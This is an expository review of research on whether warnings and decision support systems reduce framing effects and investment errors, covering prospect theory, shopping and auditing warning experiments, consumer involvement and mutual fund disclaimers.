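# Can decision support systems and warnings debias human judgement? Evidence from investment and framing experiments

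## Framing effects, investment errors and how debiasing is measured

Debiasing is any measure that removes a cognitive bias or makes it smaller or rarer. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard of correct reasoning, such as the rules of probability. A saver shows bias by guessing inflation too low year after year, but not by guessing too high one year and too low the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of cognitive bias in 1974, and researchers have since catalogued dozens of biases and tried to correct them, with mixed results.

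Some remedies for bias use a decision support system, which is software that supplies information, structure or advice to a person who still makes the decision. Examples include a brokerage screen that charts a fund's past returns and a program that estimates what a share is worth. Such a system already determines what its user sees, so it is a convenient place to put a remedy, such as a warning, a question that makes the user stop and think, feedback on earlier choices or a different graph.

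Soll, Milkman and Payne (2015), in *A User's Guide to Debiasing*, define debiasing to include repackaging facts a person could already use, but not supplying new ones, since a person who lacked those facts may have reasoned perfectly well from what she had. For example, Americans can start drawing their state pension at any age from 62 to 70, and many start at 62, when the payments are much smaller. A graph of the money available over the years under each starting age may change their choice, even though a retiree could work out the same information with patience and a calculator.

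The same authors distinguish judgements that fail to match reality, such as a wrong forecast, from judgements that are inconsistent with each other, where two answers cannot both be right even though neither is wrong on its own. The framing effect, a change in judgement or choice caused by describing the same facts differently, is a failure of consistency.

### The Asian disease problem

The standard demonstration of framing effects comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. They described the outcomes as lives saved to one group of 152 students and as deaths to a second group of 155.

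| Description | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | Program A: "200 people will be saved" | Program B: "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved"; otherwise nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | Program C: "400 people will die" | Program D: "1/3 probability that nobody will die"; otherwise all 600 | 22% | 78% |

Programs A and C are identical, as are B and D, and each of the four leaves 200 people alive on average. Under expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under risk, a rational person weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. The theory allows a person to prefer either certainty or a gamble, but not to prefer A to B and then D to C, because the outcomes have not changed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students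 (72 minus 22 per cent) would have switched with the wording. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

### What prospect theory adds

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. In the theory, people evaluate gains and losses from a reference point rather than final states, such as total wealth or total survivors. The wording of a problem can move that point. "Saved" sets it at 600 dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at nobody dead, so every death is a loss.

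A value function *v* then turns each gain or loss into a subjective value. It flattens out in both directions, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, so a loss carries more weight than a gain of equal size, which is called loss aversion. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, quotes the formula Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992: *v* = *x*^0.88 for a gain of size *x*, and *v* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of size *x*.

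Putting the disease problem through that formula shows what does the work. (This treats lives like dollars and leaves the probabilities as they stand; the full theory also replaces each probability with a "decision weight", which is too low for moderate and high probabilities and so favours the sure gain a little further.)

- Lives saved: the sure 200 is worth 200^0.88, about 106. The gamble is worth a third of 600^0.88, about 93. The sure option wins.
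- Lives lost: the sure 400 deaths are worth −2.25 × 400^0.88, about −439. The gamble is worth two thirds of −2.25 × 600^0.88, about −418. The gamble wins.

The factor 2.25 multiplies both options in the second case, so it cannot change which one is preferred. The reversal comes from the curvature of the function and the shift of the reference point, and a person with no loss aversion would show it too. Loss aversion matters when a single option mixes gains with losses. By the same formula, a person who could lose $100 on a fair coin toss would want a prize of about $250 before accepting. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates that found an average loss-aversion factor of 1.955, so it is fair to say that losses count roughly twice as much as gains.

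Tversky and Kahneman called their own theory approximate and incomplete, and there are competing theories. Fuzzy-trace theory supposes that people reduce the numbers to a gist. They would then prefer "some people saved" to "some saved or none saved", but prefer "some die or none die" to "some die". This produces the same reversal without a value function. Kühberger interprets the recent evidence as showing that most people follow some hybrid of the proposed models.

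### The same errors with money

Investors often face options that can end above or below a reference point, and they often make decisions one at a time although the results add up. Tversky and Kahneman tested how people handle decisions whose results add up. They gave 150 people two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain, most gambled on the loss, and 73% did both. Added up, that pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better pair.

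The authors concluded from this that real portfolios are so complicated that people could not combine the options without "computational aids", even if they wanted to. This is an early argument for using decision support to correct bias, and a modest one, because the aid only has to add the options together.

The choice of reference point can also affect how much risk people take. Tversky and Kahneman describe a racegoer who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race of the day. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 if outcomes are measured from the racegoer's current position. If they are measured from the start of the day, it offers a chance to break even or a slightly larger loss, and prospect theory predicts more risk-taking in that frame. Consistent with this prediction, long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. An investor who judges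 a falling share by its purchase price is in much the same position.

Other investment errors don't depend on wording and appear when judgements are compared with the facts. Soll and colleagues report a nine-year study in which chief financial officers forecast the yearly return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as a range they were 80% sure of. The true return fell inside the range 33% of the time. Many savers also start too late because they believe that investments grow in a straight line, when growth at a constant rate of interest compounds. Anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it, can distort a forecast even when the number is arbitrary.

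### Framing a gamble and framing an attribute

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which the options differ in risk and the wording changes how much risk people accept. Much of what shoppers and investors read uses a simpler kind, attribute framing, which describes one property of one thing in positive or negative terms. For example, a butcher can label the same minced beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". This involves no gamble, so attitudes to risk cannot explain the effect. The usual explanation is that people associate "lean" with good things and "fat" with bad ones. A third type, goal framing, contrasts the benefits of doing something with the disadvantages of not doing it. Meta-analyses find that its effects are very small and mostly insignificant.

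The original disease experiment produced a framing effect of 50 percentage points, which is unusually large. Kühberger and colleagues pooled more than 40 studies of similar problems in 1999 and found that 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a difference of 22 points. A more recent study that varied the subject, stakes, probabilities and layout found a difference of about 26 points. Researchers testing a debiasing method should therefore expect an initial bias of roughly 22 to 26 points, about half the textbook figure.

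The measured size of an attribute framing effect depends heavily on what the experimenter asks. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies of food in which framing shifted people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. There is also some evidence that the effect shrinks or vanishes once people have tried the product. An intervention that removes a framing effect on attitudes may therefore have little effect on what people buy.

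### Is it an error to respond to a frame?

Calling the framing effect a bias assumes that the two descriptions convey the same information, which several researchers deny. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, whose argument Kühberger summarises, point out that speakers do not choose their words at random. People tend to call a glass half full when it was empty before, and more generally they mention a property when there is more of it than they expected. A listener who hears that 200 people will be saved can reasonably infer from the wording that this is a good result, and using that information is not a mistake.

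In 2014, David Mandel raised a more literal objection, that "200 people will be saved" may mean *at least* 200 will be. Read that way, Program A saves 200 or more and 400 or more die under Program C, while the gambles still average 200 survivors. People who choose A in one version and D in the other are therefore choosing the option with more expected survivors each time. In Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the text made clear that the numbers were exact.

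Kühberger's own work suggests something similar. The sure option in the disease problem leaves out what happens to the other 400 people, whereas the gamble spells out both of its outcomes. Completing the sure option ("200 saved and 400 not saved") makes the framing effect disappear. But the completed option contains both frames, so completing it may have cleared up an ambiguity or may just have removed the framing.

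The wording of numbers can also mislead people. In *Numbers do not add up!*, Macchi and Zulato (2021) gave 150 students a well-known problem about choosing surgery or radiation for lung cancer. Of those who read survival figures, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% of those who read death figures. The death figures were running totals: of 100 surgical patients, 10 would die during treatment, 32 by the end of one year and 66 by the end of five. Some students misread them as separate counts and added them, getting 108 deaths among 100 patients. These students needed a clearer table, and the framing effect disappeared when a second experiment gave figures that could be added (10, then 22 more, then 34 more).

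There is good evidence that hidden meanings in the wording don't fully explain framing effects. In 2016, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin taught participants that 200 saved meant 400 dead, quizzed them on it, and still found robust framing effects. Starlings show a similar pattern without any wording to interpret. Kühberger describes birds that had learned to expect either one food pellet or seven, and their preference for a gamble between two and six pellets depended on which number they had learned to expect. Hidden meanings also can't justify the choice of the 73% who picked the pair of bets that was $10 worse in every case.

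The objections refute the blanket claim that every response to a frame is irrational, but they are a weaker defence of the shopper who is swayed by the word "lean". Reading meaning into a speaker's choice of words works well in conversation, but it misleads shoppers when a butcher writes "lean" on every tray, because the label then gives no information about the beef. *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* (Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman, 2009) offers a useful test, which is whether the person would still endorse the decision after cool reflection and would regard it as right if someone else had made it. Paying more for the word "lean" would usually fail this test, because few people would do so knowingly.

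### Measuring a bias and its removal

An experiment on framing usually assigns people at random to a positive or a negative description of the same problem. The framing gap, G, is the average response under the positive description minus the average under the negative one. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure option under the positive description and 22% did under the negative one, so G is 50 percentage points. If the wording made no difference, G would be zero. Because the standard is consistency, researchers don't need to know the right answer to the problem.

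To test a remedy, the experimenter needs four groups, two with the remedy and two without. The debiasing effect is the gap without it minus the gap with it:

debiasing effect = G(control) − G(treated)

Suppose people rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they are to buy a fund. Half read that it beat the market in seven of the last ten years, and the other half read that it failed to beat the market in three of them. The researcher tests three warnings. The numbers in this table are invented.

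| Condition | Positive description | Negative description | Framing gap G | Debiasing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 68 | 48 | 20 | |
| Warning 1 | 61 | 55 | 6 | 14 |
| Warning 2 | 56 | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| Warning 3 | 50 | 58 | −8 | 28 |

Warning 1 removes 14 of the 20 points separating ratings under the two descriptions. Warning 2 makes everyone 12 points more reluctant to buy but debiases nobody, because the description matters exactly as much as before. That reluctance might still be a good thing if the fund is a bad one. An experimenter who tested only the positive description would wrongly conclude that Warning 2 debiases more, because ratings there fall by 12 points under Warning 2 and by 7 under Warning 1.

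Warning 3 has the largest debiasing effect in the table, but it is not the best of the three, because its readers now prefer the fund when it is described negatively. This new error is called overcorrection, and it occurs when a person adjusts too much for a bias or adjusts for one that was absent. It can be detected only if the researcher reports the remaining gap as well as the debiasing effect. A gap can also shrink because a frightening message pushes every rating close to zero, which leaves the two averages little room to differ.

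Debiasing effects are hard to detect. With groups of equal size, showing that a remedy has halved a framing gap takes about sixteen times as many participants as showing, equally reliably, that the gap exists. The reduction is half the size of the original gap, so detecting it requires four times as many participants per group. Measuring it also involves comparing four group averages instead of two, which doubles the variance and therefore the required group size, and there are twice as many groups to fill. A small experiment that finds no debiasing therefore provides little evidence either way about whether the remedy works.

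The same subtraction gives the debiasing effect for errors measured against reality, but bias is defined differently. The finance chiefs claimed 80% certainty and were right 33% of the time, a bias of 47 points. If a tool raised their accuracy to 60% while their stated certainty stayed at 80%, the bias would fall to 20 points, a debiasing effect of 27 points.

### Changing the person or changing the screen

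Fischhoff (1982), in *Debiasing*, compared trying to remove a bias to destructive testing, in which engineers load a design until it breaks to learn how it worked. In the same way, applying a remedy also tests what caused the error. He sorted remedies by whether the fault is assumed to lie in the judge, the task, or a mismatch between the two.

Later classifications build on his. In 2004, the decision researcher Richard Larrick proposed three groups: cognitive strategies, which teach people to reason differently; motivational strategies, which use incentives or make people answer for their decisions; and technological strategies, which rely on something outside the person's head. *Debiasing Judgements Using a Distributed Cognition Approach* (Dharanikota, Howie and colleagues, 2024) reviews 80 articles on the technological group, which it defines broadly enough to include checklists and even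 other people.

Soll and colleagues reduce the scheme to two approaches, modifying the person and modifying the environment. Training, which modifies the person, works best on a specific task that the trainee will soon perform, but it transfers poorly to other tasks. For example, experts whose confidence is well calibrated in their own field are as overconfident as anyone else outside it. A designer can modify the environment to help people think better, for instance by graphing how savings compound. The designer can also leave the bias in place and work around it. One pension plan does this by taking higher contributions only out of future pay rises, so that take-home pay never falls and loss aversion gives people no reason to resist.

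Dharanikota and colleagues treat incentives as a way of changing the person, while Soll and colleagues treat them as a change to the environment. Incentives help mostly when the error comes from laziness. Paying people to be right can make them apply a wrong method with more energy, and in a setting as noisy as the stock market, it can lead them to look for patterns that don't exist.

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, use "debiasing" only for training, warnings and feedback, which need the decision maker's active effort, and call changes to the environment "choice architecture". The distinction is useful, but software often combines the two, since one screen can show both a warning and a redesigned graph. None of the 100 experiments they reviewed directly compared debiasing with choice architecture, so their relative merits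 remain largely a matter of opinion.

An early review by Fischhoff covered four ways to debias people: warning them that a bias was possible, describing its direction, giving some feedback, and providing a long programme of personal training. According to Milkman and colleagues, the first three achieved very little and training brought only moderate improvement. Warnings may fail partly because people readily see biases in others but miss them in themselves, and so assume the warning applies to someone else. Warnings are still the easiest remedy to add to a screen, and researchers have kept testing them, including Cheng and Wu, who used an online shopping task in 2010.

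## Warnings and personal involvement in online shopping

Giving shoppers more information does not protect them from framing effects. In *Did Information Amount Matter in Framing Effect?*, Fei-Fei Cheng, Chin-Shan Wu and colleagues (2007) varied how many attributes of a product people read about, and found a framing effect at every level. Extra positive facts raised people's ratings of the product, but extra negative facts did not lower them. Cheng and Wu later tried a different remedy, warning shoppers that the wording might be influencing them.

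In *Debiasing the framing effect*, Cheng and Wu (2010) gave people an online shopping task. The message about the product was either positive or negative, and it came with no warning, a weak warning or a strong one. They also compared people with high and low involvement, meaning how much the product or decision matters to them personally. A keen photographer, for example, is highly involved in choosing a camera but probably not in choosing a kettle. These combinations made twelve groups, and Cheng and Wu measured people's attitude to the product and their intention to buy it.

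Without a warning, people responded more favourably to the positive message than to the negative one. A weak warning reduced this framing gap, and a strong warning eliminated it. The weak warning was enough to close the gap among highly involved people, but less involved people needed the strong one. Septiari and Goedono (2020), in *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*, summarise the result more cautiously, saying that the warnings mitigated the effect on attitudes but did not eliminate it.

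Even the cautious version is better than Fischhoff's early review would suggest, since warnings achieved very little there. It fits better with some later studies that Septiari and Goedono describe, in which warnings reduced but did not remove anchoring (one study) and hindsight bias, the belief after an event that one had seen it coming (two studies). In 2002, Clarkson, Emby and Watt studied people who judged auditors by how things had turned out, and found that a simple instruction to avoid this did little, while a strongly worded one did more.

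### When a gap stops being significant

The result is based on which framing gaps were statistically significant, and such patterns are easy to misread. Researchers usually call a gap significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate. Suppose the framing gap is 12 points without a warning and 8 points with one, and each estimate has a standard error of 5. Only the first gap is significant. But the gap is just 4 points smaller with the warning, and the standard error of that difference is about 7 because it combines the random error of both gaps (√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1). This experiment would therefore provide almost no evidence that the warning had an effect.

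The proper test is of the debiasing effect itself, G(control) − G(treated). Statisticians call this difference an interaction between the frame and the warning because it measures how much the effect of one depends on the other. Septiari and Goedono report that Cheng and Wu found a significant interaction, which supports the claim that the warnings changed how much the wording mattered.

The claim about involvement needs a further test. If a weak warning works better on highly involved people, then its debiasing effect must be larger for them than for everyone else:

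[G(high, no warning) − G(high, weak warning)] − [G(low, no warning) − G(low, weak warning)] > 0

The finding that involved shoppers need only a weak warning is a three-way interaction between warning, framing and involvement. It involves eight group averages, and a significant interaction between warning and framing does not establish it. If less involved shoppers started with a larger framing gap, a weak warning could reduce both groups' gaps by the same number of points and still leave a significant gap only among the less involved. Detecting a three-way interaction also requires a very large sample. Unless a test of that interaction supports the finding, it is a reasonable hypothesis that fits the data, and designers should not treat it as settled.

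### A similar experiment with auditors

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the twelve-group experiment as of December 2026. The closest follow-up is Septiari and Goedono's own, which kept the two frames and three warning levels but left out involvement and moved the task from shopping to auditing.

Septiari and Goedono's 78 participants, mostly accounting undergraduates at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia, played auditors estimating how much a manufacturer should set aside for customers who would never pay. Management proposed 600,000 rupiah, while the case material pointed to about 700,000. After participants made a first estimate, a decision aid recommended 750,000. Some participants read that the aid was right in 8 cases out of 10, others that it was wrong in 2 out of 10. They could then revise their estimate. Septiari and Goedono measured reliance by dividing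 the change in a participant's estimate by the gap between the first estimate and the aid's recommendation, so 0 means ignoring the aid and 1 means adopting its recommendation.

The weak warning told people that information "described in different ways can affect your judgment" and asked them to guard against bias. The strong warning told them that the statement about the aid's reliability was worded positively (or negatively) and might affect their choice. The strong warning therefore differed mainly in identifying the frame that the reader saw. On a seven-point scale of strength, participants rated the weak warning at 3.48 and the strong warning at 6.23.

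| Warning | Reliance, "right 8 times in 10" | Reliance, "wrong 2 times in 10" | Framing gap | Debiasing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.29 | |
| Weak | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The key test, the interaction between frame and warning, was significant (p = .029). But the weak warning worked as well as the strong one, unlike in Cheng and Wu's overall results, possibly because these participants were all highly involved. They had read that a misstatement would almost certainly get their firm sued, and Cheng and Wu's highly involved shoppers also needed only a weak warning. However, Septiari and Goedono got consistent results when they ran a version without the lawsuit on 30 students, although 30 people across six groups are too few to show much.

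The estimates are also very imprecise, because each group had only 12 to 14 people. Based on the paper's standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the strong warning's debiasing effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.47. The gap that remained under the strong warning could plausibly be as large as 0.21, more than two thirds of the original. The data therefore provide fairly good evidence that the warnings reduced the gap, but hardly any that they eliminated it.

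Another problem is that Septiari and Goedono excluded 26 of the 104 participants for failing a check on whether they had understood the materials and noticed the warning. They found no significant difference between the participants they excluded and those they kept. Still, real users also overlook warnings, so an analysis that excludes inattentive people will tend to overstate a warning's effect on everyone who is shown it.

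The framing gap closed because reliance on the aid fell by more than half among people who read the positive description, while it barely changed among those who read the negative description. The two groups became consistent because people ignored an aid that was right 80% of the time, and the framing gap doesn't show whether their estimates improved.

### Written warnings and pictures

A second follow-up, *The online framing effect* (Chen and Chang, 2016), also examined online shopping and compared written warnings with picture warnings. People who saw a written warning still had higher intentions to buy after a positive message than after a negative one. Among people who saw a picture warning, the difference was not significant.

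The experiment can't establish that written warnings failed or that pictures worked, although the results look that way. *The Online Framing Effect* (Chang, 2012), the thesis on the same experiment, reports that every participant saw one kind of warning or the other. Without an unwarned group there is no G(control), so we can't tell whether the written warning halved the gap or left it unchanged. The gap was significant with text but not with pictures, and, as with the earlier pattern of this kind, we need a test of the difference between the two gaps.

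In *Making Warnings About Misleading Advertising and Product Recalls More Effective*, Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) found that warnings based on imagery changed both people's stated attitudes and their implicit ones, the quick associations that people don't report directly. Warnings without imagery changed only the stated attitudes. If attribute framing works through pleasant and unpleasant associations, as is usually thought, a written warning may correct what shoppers say about a product without changing the association. However, the study examined misleading advertising and product recalls, not framing.

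### Why involvement might matter

The usual argument for involvement comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed to explain when people respond to a message's content and when to its surface. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through by checking its claims and relating them to what one already knows. People do this when they are able and have a reason to, and involvement gives them a reason. They then take what the model calls the central route, where persuasion depends on the message's substance. People who don't care much take the peripheral route, where simple cues, such as a pleasant word, have more influence.

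The model offers a simple explanation of Cheng and Wu's pattern. From a weak warning, readers learn only that wording can mislead, so they still have to find the frame, restate the facts the other way round and reconsider. Involved shoppers will make that effort, but less involved ones will skim past and need a warning that completes more of these steps for them. *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects* (2016) makes the related argument, about the terms "global warming" and "climate change", that drawing people's attention to the words that carry a frame may be enough if the frame works through quick rules of thumb that conscious thought can replace.

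This account assumes that careful thought weakens framing effects, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kühberger cites experiments in which time pressure enlarged the effect and forced deliberation shrank it. The most systematic test, LeBoeuf and Shafir's *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (2003), found no such benefit. They gave 365 Princeton students up to seven framing problems, including the Asian disease problem. They asked half the students to justify their choices, and measured everyone's "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. All seven problems produced clear framing effects. Only one of 28 interactions was significant, about what chance would produce, and in that case, a choice between surgery and radiation, giving reasons made the framing effect larger.

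LeBoeuf and Shafir also explain why other researchers had come to believe that careful thought reduces framing effects. In one earlier experiment, keen thinkers showed no significant framing effect and reluctant thinkers did, but the keen thinkers' answers still leaned in the usual direction. In another, students spent 50 minutes on a problem before choosing, and a framing gap of 18 percentage points remained on the disease problem.

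In their second experiment, they gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. Among keen thinkers (students high in need for cognition), 79% chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of the others. But on the first version they saw, the keen thinkers were as susceptible to the frame as everyone else. Thinking made people more consistent once they had seen both descriptions, but it did not lead them to come up with the second one themselves.

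These results don't refute Cheng and Wu, because need for cognition is a general trait, whereas involvement depends on the product. However, LeBoeuf and Shafir cite other studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices, and people with money at stake as susceptible as people without. Their results also suggest that a strong warning might work better for a different reason, because it shows readers how the facts have been framed, which a general appeal to be careful does not.

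### When involvement makes the frame stronger

The elaboration likelihood model also implies that, even without a warning, the label "75% fat free" should hardly affect someone who cares about fat, because she should work out for herself that a quarter of the meat is fat. Donovan and Jalleh (1999) set out to confirm this in *Positively versus Negatively Framed Product Attributes* but found the reverse.

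Donovan and Jalleh showed students at the University of Western Australia hamburger meat labelled "75% lean", "75% fat free" or "25% fat", and analysed 138 sets of ratings. They measured involvement with a single question about how concerned people were about fat in their food. The two 75% labels produced nearly identical ratings, so the researchers combined them. The table gives the framing gap on each five-point scale, calculated from their averages. Larger numbers mean a bigger advantage for the 75% labels.

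| Rating | Gap, highly involved | Gap, less involved | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy | 0.95 | 0.32 | No |
| Taste | 1.16 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Quality | 1.25 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Greasiness | 1.21 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Leanness | 1.32 | 0.65 | No (p = .12) |

The gap was larger among highly involved people on every measure, entirely because they rated the "25% fat" label much more harshly than less involved people did. The two groups rated the 75% labels about the same. Donovan and Jalleh argue that the word "fat" draws attention to the fat, which matters most to people who already worry about it.

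They also doubt that the labels are truly equivalent, since a hamburger can contain things other than meat and fat. In a follow-up with 45 students, about a quarter thought that "75% lean" meat was less than 25% fat. Some of the involved students may therefore have been reasoning carefully from an ambiguous label, which would make their larger gap less of an error. But ambiguity does not fully explain the preference, because about half of the 45 remarked unprompted that the three labels meant the same and still preferred a 75% label. One said, "I know they're the same, but I wouldn't buy the 25% fat one". A warning that only informs such people that the descriptions are equivalent would add nothing to what they already know.

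Research on health messages found a different pattern again. Maheswaran and Meyers-Levy (1990), in *The Influence of Message Framing and Issue Involvement*, tested messages encouraging students to have their cholesterol checked. One version described the benefits of taking the test, and the other described losing the same benefits by not taking it. To vary involvement, they told some students that cholesterol and heart disease affected even people of their age, and others that it mainly affected much older people. The positive message was more persuasive when involvement was low, and the negative message when it was high. Involvement therefore changed the sign of the framing gap G rather than shrinking it towards zero. Block and Keller (1995), in *When to Accentuate the Negative*, interpret this as an effect of motivation, in which positive messages are more persuasive when people have little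 wish to process the message.

Maheswaran and Meyers-Levy drew on the same elaboration likelihood model, but assumed that careful readers give more weight to negative information. Donovan and Jalleh object that a benefit lost is no more relevant than the same benefit gained, so someone thinking carefully should consider both. They also point out that both groups of students scored above the midpoint for involvement, so the study compared fairly involved people with very involved ones. Four later studies on health did not find the same interaction, though three were honours theses. The messages also used goal framing, which differs from describing a product.

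Neither pattern has held up reliably since. Covey, in *The Role of Dispositional Factors in Moderating Message Framing Effects*, reviewed 50 experiments on health messages and found that involvement in the issue was among the less consistent influences on framing. Two experiments on shopping from 2013, with an overlapping group of researchers, point in opposite directions:

- Gamliel and Herstein (2013), in *Involvement moderates the effect of message framing on consumers' perceived monetary gain*, had 238 people consider products that differed in price and quality. The frame changed how much highly involved people thought they would save by buying the cheaper product, and had no such effect on the less involved. It did not change what either group chose.
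- Gamliel, Herstein and colleagues (2013), in *Framing and involvement effects on consumers' brand choice*, asked 837 people in Portugal, Turkey and Israel about two brands of sunscreen. Here the negative frame had the stronger effect on perceived gains and on choice, but only among the less involved.

Saqib (2014), in *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect*, offers a way to reconcile some of this. In two studies based on the Asian disease problem, high involvement enlarged the framing effect when the choice was emotional, as it is when lives are at stake, and reduced it when the choice was rational. Saqib attributes the effect largely to the negative feeling that a certain loss provokes. Taghiyareh and Karimi (2010), in *The Influence of Framing Effect on Choosing*, had already reported framing effects when participants were emotionally involved in the fate of the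 people in danger. However, Cheng, Burns and Revie (2021), in *Risky-choice framing and its null effect on integral emotions*, found that framing had no effect on the emotions aroused by the decision itself, which does not fit easily with an explanation based on feelings.

A simple model shows why involvement could push either way. Suppose an attribute affects a person's rating by *w* × *a*, where *w* is how much she cares about the attribute and *a* is how good the description makes it seem. The framing gap is then

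G = *w* × [*a*(positive) − *a*(negative)]

Involvement raises *w* almost by definition. If involved people are also less misled by the wording, the difference in brackets gets smaller. If involvement doubled *w* and cut the difference by 30%, the gap would grow by 40%, even though the person was thinking more clearly. The gap shrinks only if involvement reduces the difference by a larger factor than it raises *w*. That may happen when a shopper compares prices, but seems less likely when she finds fat disgusting or is deciding who lives. Donovan and Jalleh tested whether involvement shrinks the gap by itself, whereas Cheng and Wu claim that it helps a warning shrink the gap, so both findings could be true.

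### Designing for shoppers of unknown involvement

An online shop can seldom tell how much a purchase matters to the customer. Price is a poor guide, since a parent may agonise over a cheap toy and a rich customer may buy a television without much thought. Cheng and Wu's results suggest that the strong warning is the safer default, because it worked for both groups while the weak one worked for only one. The contrary studies give designers no reason to do less for involved customers. If Donovan and Jalleh are right, those customers sometimes show the larger framing effect to begin with.

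A strong warning should give specific advice, rather than just be more emphatic. *Designing Warning Messages for Detecting Biased Online Product Recommendations* reports an online experiment on recommendation software that favours the merchant. It describes a plain warning, with no advice on how to detect the bias, as a double-edged sword. For a framed attribute, good advice is easy to generate, because the software can do the subtraction and print "75% lean, 25% fat". This gives the shopper the second description that LeBoeuf and Shafir's students needed to be consistent, even if she would not have worked it out herself. None of these studies compared a two-sided label with a strong warning, so this is an inference from how the effects seem to work.

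A warning should probably also come before the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people picked a book, and the researchers then explained the experiment and let them reconsider. The share who kept their book fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the condition. Some may have kept the book because they liked it, but a shop that leaves its warning until the checkout page should not expect many customers to go back and choose again.

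Recent evidence gives designers little reason to tailor messages to shoppers' involvement. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model on 529 people, in one high-involvement and one low-involvement domain. Explanations that framed the sustainable option favourably, or that mentioned what other people choose, brought the share choosing it to between 62% and 71% in each domain. The effect did not differ significantly between the domains (p = .98), though this does not prove that involvement makes no difference. The experiment also compared favourable framing with an ordinary recommendation and did not test a warning. Still, the result suggests that a shop would gain more from testing one clear message on all its customers than from guessing which of them are highly involved.

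## Risk warnings and disclaimers for investors

Advertisements for American mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares or bonds, often quote impressive past returns. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the industry, requires these advertisements to carry a disclaimer such as "past performance does not guarantee future results" because many investors chase returns, meaning they buy whichever fund has done well lately.

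Return chasing is judged by accuracy rather than consistency, the standard used for framing effects. It is an error only if past returns are a poor guide to future ones.

### Why past returns predict so little

Share prices adjust quickly to public information. If everyone knows that a company's new drug will sell well, its shares are already expensive, and a fund manager can expect no unusual gain from buying them. Prices then move mainly in response to unforeseen news, so it is very hard to pick winning shares consistently.

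Luck alone produces some excellent performance records. If 1,024 fund managers each had a 50% chance of beating the market every year, about 32 would beat it five years running. Fund companies can also choose which records to advertise. Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021) explain in *Persistence is futile* that some companies start several new funds, discard those that do badly and promote the others.

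Fees are a better guide because investors know them in advance and pay them every year. Investors as a group own the whole market, so their average return before fees is the market's return, and every dollar of fees leaves them a dollar worse off. Newall and Parker estimate in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture* (2019) that cutting the average fee on American share funds from 0.7% to 0.6% a year would have saved investors $8 billion in 2014.

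Past returns contain some information. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, in *Fooled by Success* (2021), cite research finding that funds differ in lasting ways, partly because some cost more than others, and that good performance occasionally persists for a short time. But the dominant view in finance is that managers can't consistently beat an index such as the S&P 500.

Johnson and colleagues attribute return chasing to belief in a "hot hand", the idea that a run of success makes further success more likely. The term comes from basketball, where fans were sure that players were more likely to score after a run of successful shots. Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no such effect in 1985, but in 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed that the 1985 method was biased against finding one, and that correcting the bias reveals a hot hand. The fans may therefore have been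 right about basketball, but this is not evidence that mutual funds have hot hands.

### Testing the required disclaimer

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested whether the SEC's disclaimer has any effect. They showed people advertisements for funds with high past returns, with either no disclaimer, the required one or a stronger one. Dow Jones reported at the time that more than 500 students at two universities took part.

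People who saw the required disclaimer were just as likely to invest as people who saw none, and they expected the same returns. A stronger disclaimer, which Newall and Parker reproduce, began "Do not expect the fund's quoted past performance to continue in the future". It explained that funds that have beaten their rivals generally don't keep doing so, and that strong performance is often due to chance. This disclaimer worked much better, although it did not completely dissuade people from relying on past returns.

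One explanation is that investors already know that nothing is guaranteed. If someone says that dark clouds don't guarantee rain, we are more likely to conclude that they are a fairly good sign of rain than that they are irrelevant to the weather. Investors may make the same inference from the SEC's sentence, just as people draw conclusions from a speaker's choice to call a glass half full.

The researchers conceded that their experiment probably overstates the effect of any warning, because students in a study read an advertisement more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine. The required disclaimer failed even with these attentive readers.

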